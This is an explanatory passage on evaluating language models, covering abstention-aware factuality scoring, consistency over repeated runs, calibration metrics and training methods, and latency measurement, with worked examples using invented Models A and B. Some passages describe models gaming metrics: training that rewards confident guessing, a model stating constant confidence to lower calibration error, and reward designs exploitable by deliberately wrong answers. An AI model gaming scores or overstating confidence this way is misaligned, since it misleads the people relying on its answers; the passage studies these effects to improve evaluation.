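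Benchmarks have begun to change as well. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in the latest version of its Intelligence Index, a composite measure of ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. If the hallucination part is scored as 100% minus the hallucination rate, Model A would earn 8.0 of those 15 points and Model B 6.5, using the invented figures. Another of the company's indexes, for models that make decisions about documents, uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, and, according to Artificial Analysis, adds an option to decline. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, the company removed questions that were public or had become too easy and revised faulty ones, so a difference from an older score may reflect changes to the questions.

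Web search helps with facts that a model has not learned, but models that use it still hallucinate. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, poses multi-turn questions about law, medicine, research and programming and checks whether sources support the model's claims. The best system in its original results, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Much stronger models have appeared since. HalluHard's rate measures unsupported claims, so it is not comparable with Carbon's 4.2%. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing over abstaining when a search finds nothing useful.

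### Getting easy questions right every time

Because a model samples its words, it may answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, measured how often this happens on easy tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. It has 136 families of four closely related questions, and the researchers ran each question six times on 18 models.

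If a model gets *c* of *n* runs right, the estimated probability that *k* runs would all be right is

$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

When five of six runs are correct, single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is only 5/15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues score a family by multiplying this four-run figure across its four questions, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row. One wrong answer in a family's 24 runs therefore lowers its score from 100% to 33%.

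The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and had a family score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time on a single try, 6.6 points lower, but its family score was 63.0%, which was 29.4 points lower. On average, about half of the models' shortfall came from questions they got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions they sometimes got right. Repeating a question would reveal inconsistency only in the second group.

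Requiring 16 right answers widened the gaps between the 18 models, but ranking them by single-try accuracy instead would swap only two pairs of neighbours. The 16-answer ranking differs much more from a ranking by general ability. The table compares four models whose scores Artificial Analysis highlighted when it launched the latest Intelligence Index in October 2026. The two GPT models ran at slightly different reasoning settings in the two tests.

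| Model | Intelligence Index | First Exam, single try | First Exam, all 16 right | First Exam rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 12th |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 96.8% | 83.4% | 4th |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | 96.1% | 79.1% | 6th |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 94.1% | 76.6% | 7th |

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rank in the same order on both tests, but Claude Opus 5.5 is first on one and last on the other. Refusals explain only a small part of this difference. If Kelly and colleagues had counted refusals and other failures to answer as correct, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%, still the lowest of the four. It was furthest behind on tasks that involve images, which make up 58% of the benchmark. On reasoning and language tasks it scored 79.6%, close to GPT-6.1 Sol's 80.4%. For a firm that only processes text, the reasoning and language results are more relevant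 than the overall ranking.

Two of the strongest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra, are about equally reliable on two tests. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks about scientific images, each run three times. Gemini got all three runs right on 103 tasks and Astra on 101. On Humanity's First Exam, Astra scored 83.4% and Gemini 80.5%, a difference well within the margin of error.

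The First Exam figures exaggerate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the models they used to build the benchmark had got wrong. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people, without tools, correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions from each family, but nobody tested them on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. The benchmark does show that models with single-try scores in the nineties can differ substantially in how often they fail during a long series of similar tasks.

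### A procedure for checking factuality

Before running the test, the team should decide how heavily to penalise wrong answers and tell both models in the prompt that they may abstain. It should also decide how to count hedged answers, because a grader that accepts any answer mentioning the right option would favour models that hedge. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the First Exam questions they got wrong, compared with 7% for OpenAI's.

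The report should give each model's counts of right, wrong and abstained answers, and its accuracy, error rate and hallucination rate. It should also state the break-even penalty for a wrong answer, so that readers with different needs can draw their own conclusions. Listing the questions that A declined and B got wrong will show where the new errors are. For long answers, the team should report the number of correct and wrong claims per answer and the average length. The invented test has enough questions to show that B makes more errors, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 20 points for the increase. Its estimate of the gain in accuracy is less precise, at 2 to 10 points.

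Most teams will use a language model as the grader, and people should check a sample of its verdicts without knowing which model wrote each answer. The sample must include answers marked right and answers marked wrong. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers that their grader had rejected, and it judged only about 3% of them possibly correct. This suggests that few rejections were unfair, but the review could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Such mistakes favour the model that guesses more. In the invented test, a grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers gives B 18 undeserved points and A only 10.

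The number of repeats depends on what the team wants to know. With *m* questions and *r* runs of each, the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_q+V_r/r}{m}}$$

where *V*_q is the variance between questions and *V*_r the variance between runs of the same question. Repeats reduce only the second part. If the two variances are equal, Model B's accuracy of 56% has a standard error of 1.6 points with one run of each question and 1.2 points with four. Asking 4,000 different questions once would take the same number of runs and reduce it to 0.8. For average accuracy, more questions are therefore better than more repeats.

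Repeats are more useful when the questions are fixed. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) tests whether companies that host open models preserve the models' accuracy. When Artificial Analysis increased the runs per question on its long-document test from 10 to 25, the average 95% interval narrowed from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. The extra runs alone would have narrowed it to about ±3.0, and the rest may be due to two corrected answer keys and an updated grader. Of the 103 hosted versions, 24 scored significantly below Artificial Analysis' own copy of the same model, so a team should test the service its users will reach.

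The team should also test with the same reasoning setting it uses in deployment. Claude Sonnet 5.5's family score on the First Exam was 67.6% at its highest setting and 35.3% at its lowest, while Gemini 4 Neon's score was about the same at both settings. A lower setting usually makes answers faster, but it makes some models less reliable.

Repeated runs are also the only way to find out whether a model gets a particular question right every time. Six right answers out of six are weak evidence, because a model that fails 39% of the time would still produce them in about one test out of 20. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 right answers in a row. That many runs are practical only for the few questions where an error would do the most harm, such as the maximum dose of a common drug. For other questions, three to six runs of a few hundred questions will give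 a reasonable estimate of overall consistency. Some of those runs should reword the questions, since 15 of the 18 models in Humanity's First Exam failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle but rarely failed the other three variants.

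## Checking whether stated confidence can be trusted

Wrong answers do less harm if the model signals which answers are doubtful, because users can then check those and rely on the rest. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

### Token probabilities and the model's own words

On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D. Longer answers are harder, because the model splits the probability of one answer among phrasings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples 50 answers to each question, groups them by meaning and takes the share of the largest group as the model's confidence.

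The alternative is to ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100. This works with any model, including commercial ones that do not reveal their token probabilities, and users can see the number. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse. Evaluators should therefore report which of the two they measured.

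### Calibration error and the Brier score

In the invented factuality test, Model A answered 700 of the 1,000 questions and Model B answered 920. Suppose each model also stated its confidence, and used only two values:

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 400 | 332 | 83% | 2 points |
| A | 60% | 300 | 168 | 56% | 4 points |
| B | 95% | 600 | 408 | 68% | 27 points |
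| B | 80% | 320 | 152 | 47.5% | 32.5 points |

Expected calibration error, or calibration error for short, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers. Real models state many different values, so evaluators first sort the answers into bins, such as 80% to 90%. If bin *b* holds *n*_b of the *N* answers, then

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{average confidence}_b-\text{share right}_b\big|$$

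The weighted average is (400 × 2 + 300 × 4) / 700 = 2.9 points for A and (600 × 27 + 320 × 32.5) / 920 = 28.9 points for B.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p*ᵢ in an answer and the result *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Each right answer that A gave at 85% adds 0.15², or 0.0225, and each wrong one adds 0.85², or 0.7225. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 332 × 0.0225 + 68 × 0.7225 + 168 × 0.16 + 132 × 0.36 = 131.0, and dividing by A's 700 answers gives 0.187. The same calculation for B gives 287.9 / 920 = 0.313.

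B's overconfidence would matter if a team had people review only answers below 90% confidence. B's 600 answers at 95% confidence would skip review, and 192 of them are wrong, compared with the 30 or so that 95% confidence implies. A's confidence is much more useful. With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, withholding the answers A gives at 60% confidence would raise its score from −100 to 332 − 3 × 68 = 128. The same rule would not help B, which is never less than 80% confident.

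### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Calibration error doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. B is right on 60.9% of the questions it answers, so its calibration error would be zero if it gave every answer a confidence of 60.9%. Its confidence would then give no clue about which answers to check.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the Brier score is less vulnerable to this trick, because it is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The trick can still improve a model's score, though it can't make it perfect. By stating 60.9% every time, B would improve its Brier score from 0.313 to 0.238, because the gain from correcting its overconfidence outweighs the loss of information about which answers are more likely to be right. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a model can do well on it mainly by answering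 more questions correctly.

An evaluator should therefore also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. For A, 66.4% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones are in the 85% group. The right answer has the higher confidence in 0.664 × 0.66 = 43.8% of pairs, and 44.8% are ties, so the AUROC is 0.66. For B it is 0.60. B's confidence is only slightly worse than A's at picking out the right answers, and its main fault is that it is far too high. AUROC does not measure that fault, because subtracting 20 points from every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged.

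### How training affects calibration

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities because it reduces log-perplexity, which is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could lower its loss by reducing its confidence. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

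For a whole answer, the adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a base model answers at once, but not when it must first work through a problem. In more than 650 tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. When they reasoned in writing about mathematics, they were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the 50 samples.

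Rewarding a model only for right answers does not train it to keep its probabilities accurate. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, the first with a 60% chance of being right and the second with 40%. If the model gives the first answer with probability *p* and the second otherwise, and earns 1 point for a right answer, its expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*. This is highest when *p* is 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about an answer that is right 60% of the time. Any confidence the model states in words has no effect on the reward.

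Preference tuning can add to the problem. Leng and colleagues found that reward models, which predict people's preferences during tuning, favour confident answers whether or not they are right (cited in Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*).

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example. On part of MMLU, GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.7 points after pretraining to 7.4 points after preference tuning. The same change occurs in newer open models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. In normal chat use, the tuned versions were 4.8 points more accurate on average, but their calibration error was 15.8 points higher. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 73.0%, while its calibration error rose from 4.3 to 24.2 points. Accuracy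 improved in all six models, so measuring it alone would have missed the increase in calibration error.

These models went through several stages of tuning, so the comparison does not show which stage worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues had separate checkpoints for one model, Mistral-7B. The checkpoint fine-tuned only on example answers, with the same loss as pretraining, was better calibrated than the one that then went through preference tuning with DPO. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence comes from a single model family.

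Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. When the same answer appeared in the user's message, the confidence they stated as a percentage fell by 18 points on average, and their calibration improved. Moving the answer to the user's message is easy to try, but the test probably overstates the benefit. The models rated all four options of each question, and three of the four are always wrong, so almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings would appear to improve its calibration.

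### Rewarding honest confidence

If the reward causes the damage, a different reward may prevent it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* together, and subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is

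$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

A wrong answer at 95% confidence earns −0.90, and a wrong answer at 30% earns −0.09. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest, at *p*², when the model states *p* as its confidence. The model therefore earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

The formula needs the *y* at the start because, with the penalty alone, a model could get the maximum reward by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty would have a similar problem even with the *y*. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would get less reward on average than a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

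Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
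|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points and removed almost all of the calibration error. The model trained with the ordinary reward was right 63% of the time, with a calibration error of 37 points and an AUROC of 0.50, as one would expect if it claimed to be about 100% sure of everything. The pretrained model also did badly, even though base models tend to have well-calibrated token probabilities. It had to state its confidence in words, and pretraining does not teach a model to do that.

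The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the ordinarily trained model the same instruction, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. Without the written analysis, the RLCR model's error was still only 9 points, and it used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249.

These experiments used one fairly small model, and an average error of 21 points on unfamiliar datasets is still large. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a method that further improves models trained with RLCR.

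### Measurements from 2026

Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. Scale AI calculates a calibration error for each model on its Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard, but ranks the models by accuracy.

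Independent studies show that calibration varies greatly with the task. On 15 text-labelling tasks in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had median calibration errors of 6.6 to 7.5 points. The other 16 general-purpose models had medians above 15.7. In the chart quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time. Average stated confidence was 97.9% for GPT and 89.3% for Claude, so Claude was underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was 97.8%, but it was right 84.3% of the time.

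The most extreme overconfidence comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved nine problems, or 10.3%. Its calibration error was 51.3 percentage points, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time.

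Its confidence was still useful for choosing what to work on. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. This estimate is rough because there were only nine successes, some on closely related problems. Selecting problems that the model thought it could solve also probably exaggerates its overconfidence, since such a list will include many on which it was too optimistic.

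Conversely, a model's confidence can be reasonable on average but not help to identify errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a narrow case study of whether models can recognize a teenager's writing. The correlation between confidence and correctness was +0.12 for Claude Fable 5, −0.02 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini was slightly more confident when it was wrong. The models' confidence varied little between questions, which limits how strong any correlation could be.

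*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test.

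The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. That is weak evidence, because Gemini's Brier score equals Claude's to three decimal places. A human volunteer is a better example. With one minute per question and internet access, the volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, well below Gemini's 82.7%, but had an almost identical Brier score of 0.105.

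### Temperature scaling

Calibration can change a great deal while every answer stays the same. Temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/*θ*, where *θ* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two options, Veličković and colleagues give the formula

$$p'=\frac{p^{1/\theta}}{p^{1/\theta}+(1-p)^{1/\theta}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together but keeps their order, so the model's first choice stays the same. Temperature scaling usually adjusts token probabilities, but the formula also works on stated confidence if the two options are "right" and "wrong".

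Setting *θ* = 4 lowers B's stated confidence of 95% to 67.6% and its 80% to 58.6%. Its calibration error falls from 28.9 to 4.1 points and its Brier score from 0.313 to 0.233. B's answers are no more accurate despite the better calibration, since it still gives 560 right answers and 360 wrong ones. Its AUROC also stays at 0.60.

The adjustment should apply only to the reported confidence. Raising the temperature used to generate answers would make the model choose less probable words more often, which could change the answers.

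Evaluators must test *θ* on different questions from those they used to choose it. Khan and T did this with a similar correction for Qwen3-0.6B. They used half of about 8,400 questions to fit a curve that turns the spread of the model's answer probabilities into a chance of error. On the other half, the calibration error was 3.2 points, compared with 18.1 for the model's raw confidence. For a larger version of the model, the same method left an error of 7.3 points, and adding two other measures of confidence reduced it to 2.1.

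### A procedure for checking calibration

The team can reuse the questions from the factuality test. It should ask both models for a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same words, because the wording affects the number. It also needs a rule for abstentions. Model A declined 300 questions, probably harder ones, and leaving them out makes its Brier score look better. The team can compare the models on the questions that both answered, or run a second test that asks for a best guess and a confidence every time. ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, so that models cannot improve their scores by refusing difficult questions.

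The team should choose the bins before seeing the results and use the same ones for both models. If a bin is too wide, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Narrow bins hold fewer answers, so accuracy can differ from stated confidence by chance. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model gave 900 answers at about 80% confidence and the evaluator divided them equally among 15 bins, the measured calibration error would still average about 4 points. Four or five bins are enough for a test of about 1,000 questions.

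About 250 answers in a bin are enough to estimate the share of right answers to within 5 points, if the true share is near 80%. In the mathematics study, the bin for 90% and above held a single problem, so its success rate of zero means very little. A's calibration error of 2.9 points is also weak evidence of a fault, because a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 1.8 points by chance in a test of that size. B's gaps of 27 and 32.5 points are far too large to be due to chance.

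The report should list the number of answers, average confidence and share correct in each bin, followed by the calibration error, Brier score and AUROC. If the product will treat answers above some confidence threshold differently, such as by showing them without review, the error rate above that threshold matters most. Of B's answers at 95% confidence, 32% are wrong.

Finally, the team should repeat the test on topics that nobody used to train or adjust the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to estimate whether the first one's answers were right. Its calibration error was 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 on the other datasets. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer an explanation in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy. On questions like those in the training data, the models' confidence followed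 how often they were right, but in other fields it followed how consistently they gave the same answer. In those fields, a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer will therefore express high confidence in it.

The unfamiliar set should have at least a few hundred questions, including some the model could not know. ConfidenceBench, for example, includes a question about what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. If confidence stays high on such questions, or the calibration error is much larger than on familiar topics, the product should not use the model's confidence to decide which answers on new topics can skip review.

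## Checking how long users wait

A correct answer with an accurate statement of confidence can still arrive too late to be useful. Perplexity doesn't measure this delay, because evaluators compute it on existing text, and a model gets the same score on slow hardware as on fast hardware. A win rate could reflect the delay if judges had to wait for each answer, but people often compare finished answers, and judge models always do.

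### From the request to the last token

A request may first wait in a queue. The model then processes the whole prompt and writes its answer one token at a time. Engineers use five main measures:

- time to first token, which covers the queue and the processing of the prompt
- time per later token, the average gap between tokens after the first
- total time, from the request to the last token
- throughput, the number of requests or tokens that a system handles per second
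- goodput, the number of requests per second that it completes within a time limit

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) uses a metric called capacity, the highest load at which a system stays within its limits. Capacity is closely related to goodput.

If an answer has *n* tokens, then

$$\text{total time}=\text{time to first token}+(n-1)\times\text{time per later token}$$

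In an invented example, Models A and B both take 0.5 seconds to produce the first token and 0.02 seconds for each later one. A's median answer has 250 tokens and takes 5.5 seconds, while B's has 400 tokens and takes 8.5 seconds. B writes as fast as A but takes longer to finish because it gives longer answers, which judges tend to like.

Within 10 seconds, either model can write about 475 tokens. If 5% of A's answers and 30% of B's are longer than that, A finishes 95% of its answers in time and B only 70%. At 10 requests per second, A's goodput is 9.5 requests per second and B's is 7. B would still score higher on throughput in tokens per second, because it writes more tokens for the same requests.

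The extra 3 seconds matter more for some uses than for others. Agrawal and colleagues put typical reading speed at 6 tokens per second, and both models write about 50. Someone who reads the answer as it appears reads more slowly than either model writes, so the time to first token matters most. B's longer answer mainly adds 25 seconds of reading. A programmer who needs the complete code before running it has to wait for the last token.

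Assuming the same speed for both models under load favors B, because its longer answers keep the hardware busy for longer. In the simplest queueing model, a server handles one request at a time, and both arrivals and processing times vary at random. If *s* is the average processing time and *u* is the share of time that the server is busy, the average wait, including processing, is *s*/(1 − *u*). Suppose A keeps the server busy 50% of the time, so its average wait is 2*s*. If B's answers take 1.6 times as long to write, the same requests will keep the server busy 80% of the time, and the average wait will be 1.6*s*/0.2 = 8*s*, four times as long as A's. Real servers process many requests together, so the exact figures will differ, but delays still rise steeply as a server approaches its limit.

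### Averages and slow requests

In another invented example, 95 of 100 requests take 2 seconds and the other five take 40 seconds. The average is 3.9 seconds, although no request took that time. The median is 2 seconds, and it would be the same without the slow requests. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, is 40 seconds. Engineers call these rare long waits tail latency.

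Long waits become common when one task needs many calls to the model. If each call independently has a 5% chance of being slow, the chance of at least one slow call in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One slow call raises the total from 40 seconds to 78. If slow calls instead cluster at busy times, fewer tasks will have one, but some will have several.

Agrawal and colleagues reviewed developers' evaluations of 12 serving systems, the software that runs a model for many users. Only five evaluations showed how waiting times were distributed, and only three avoided dividing times by answer length in a way that could hide delays. For example, suppose two users each wait 10 seconds in a queue, then receive answers of 10 and 1,000 tokens at 0.02 seconds per token. Total time divided by length is 1.02 seconds per token for the first user and 0.03 for the second, so the longer answer hides the same wait.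 In a real test of summarizing scientific papers, 60% of requests waited in the serving system vLLM's queue for more than 25 seconds, but a graph of time per token barely showed the delay.

Averages can also hide pauses in the middle of an answer. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, so the text arrives in bursts. In Agrawal and colleagues' test with Llama 3 70B, this cut the median time per token by a factor of 1.3 but raised the 99th percentile by a factor of 1.16. The first token also came later, because the small model had to process the prompt too.

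The 99th percentile is not enough on its own either. Sarathi-Serve, another serving system, had shorter gaps between tokens than vLLM at the 99th percentile but longer ones around the 90th. Six of the paper's eight authors had helped build Sarathi-Serve, which may have influenced the eight criteria they chose, though they marked the system down on two of them.

### Time limits in MLPerf

MLPerf is a family of speed benchmarks run by MLCommons, a non-profit industry group. For its Inference v6.0 round, MLCommons (2026) set these limits at the 99th percentile for two open reasoning models:

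| Model and scenario | Time to first token | Time per later token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 3.0 seconds | 0.080 seconds |
| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | 2.0 seconds | 0.015 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2.0 seconds | 0.080 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 seconds | 0.015 seconds |

A newer round, v6.1, came out in September 2026 (HardverFokusz.hu, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026). NVIDIA's results table for its new Vera Rubin hardware still lists 2 seconds and 0.08 seconds for DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario.

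A system that only just met the server limits for GPT-OSS would take about 35 seconds to write 400 tokens, while one that only just met the interactive limits would take 8 seconds. Models A and B, at 0.02 seconds per token, would pass the server test but not the interactive one. A buyer with a 10-second limit should therefore check which scenario a published speed comes from.

For GPT-OSS, the rules require the average answer length to stay within 10% of a reference version's, so a system cannot look faster by writing less. However, the speed test uses low reasoning effort to summarize medical articles, while the main accuracy test uses high effort on mathematics, science and programming. A further check measures accuracy in the speed-test mode, but only on the science questions. A system's published speed and accuracy are therefore measured under different conditions.

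A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, measures speed and time to first token at many levels of load. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page explains that "latency always explodes as utilization peaks", so a single figure would be misleading. The v1.0 results, which NVIDIA (2026) describes in a November post, include tests of agents whose conversation history grows with every turn.

### How delay affects people's judgement

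Copilot Arena is a code editor extension that shows a programmer two completions from different models and counts the accepted one as a vote. It holds back both completions until the slower one is ready, so that speed has less effect on the vote (Chi, Chen and colleagues, *Copilot Arena*, 2025). This makes the comparison of code quality fairer, but a model that takes 3 seconds can rank above one that takes 0.3, even if most programmers would find the slower model too slow to use.

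The longer a pair of completions took, the less likely users were to vote by accepting either one. Part of this could be because harder requests take longer, since nobody assigned the delays at random. Chi and colleagues responded by showing fast pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. A team testing a coding assistant should therefore count the suggestions users ignore as well as those they choose between.

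In written chat, people can rate slower answers higher. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing and advice tasks. The program held back the first token for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then showed the text at the same speed for everyone. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

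The effect is small, and five of the seven ratings, including trust, did not change significantly. Tan and colleagues also left out 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% over the assigned one. That rule allowed 0.4 seconds of slack in the 2-second group but 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, everyone used the same model and the researchers assigned the delays at random, so the study is better evidence than Scale AI's voting data that waiting can itself improve people's opinion of an answer.

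*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, a 2025 study, found the opposite in live conversation. Participants rated slower agents as less competent and less engaging, and were less willing to talk to them again. A pause that may seem thoughtful before written advice is awkward in conversation. Ratings are a poor measure of latency in both settings. A team that wants votes on quality alone should give both models' answers the same delay.

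### Reasoning effort and waiting time

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers let customers choose how much reasoning a model does. Users often do not see the reasoning tokens but still have to wait for them. A model can therefore have a short time to first token by the usual definition while the first visible word of its answer comes much later.

*CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out a sequence of six events from physical observations. The table gives the share of 200 questions that each model got completely right on its first attempt. CaveBench reports tokens but not seconds, so the last column converts tokens to seconds using the invented speed of Models A and B.

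| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Average tokens | Time at the invented speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 59.5% | 520 | 11 seconds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 67.0% | 1,266 | 26 seconds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 73.0% | 3,330 | 67 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 14.0% | 1,841 | 37 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 20.5% | 5,345 | 107 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 6.0% | 5,870 | 118 seconds |

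If answers could take no more than 30 seconds on average, medium effort would be the best choice for GPT-6.1 Sol. Going from low to high effort gains it 13.5 points but takes more than six times as many tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash is slower at high effort than at medium effort, and it gets 12 answers right instead of 41.

Extra reasoning helps most on hard problems. In the developer's report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased accuracy on a very hard set of mathematics problems from 25.3% to 65.6%, while the average answer grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the model already did well, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. In coding tasks, higher effort always produced more tokens, but accuracy often levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites a coding benchmark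 on which the model GLM-5.3 improved from 31.4% to 34.5% when its output rose from about 50,000 to 75,000 tokens per task. At 50 tokens per second, users would wait about 8 more minutes per task for that gain.

Switching to a slower thinking mode can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), operators used a stopwatch to time models reading symbols from eye-test charts. Switching Grok from fast to thinking mode raised its accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6% and its median time from 8 to 85 seconds. The same switch lowered GPT's accuracy from 97.0% to 93.3% and raised its time from 70 to 104 seconds. These times include the operators' handling, so they only roughly measure the models' speed.

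The settings' names are not a reliable guide either. *PetriBench* (2026) reports that settings with similar names often use very different numbers of tokens in different model families. More effort consistently improved accuracy on its own tasks, with diminishing returns, but *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found several cases in which maximum effort reduced accuracy. It recommends testing the next setting on representative questions and using it only if the gain justifies the extra cost and delay.

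### Agents and repeated attempts

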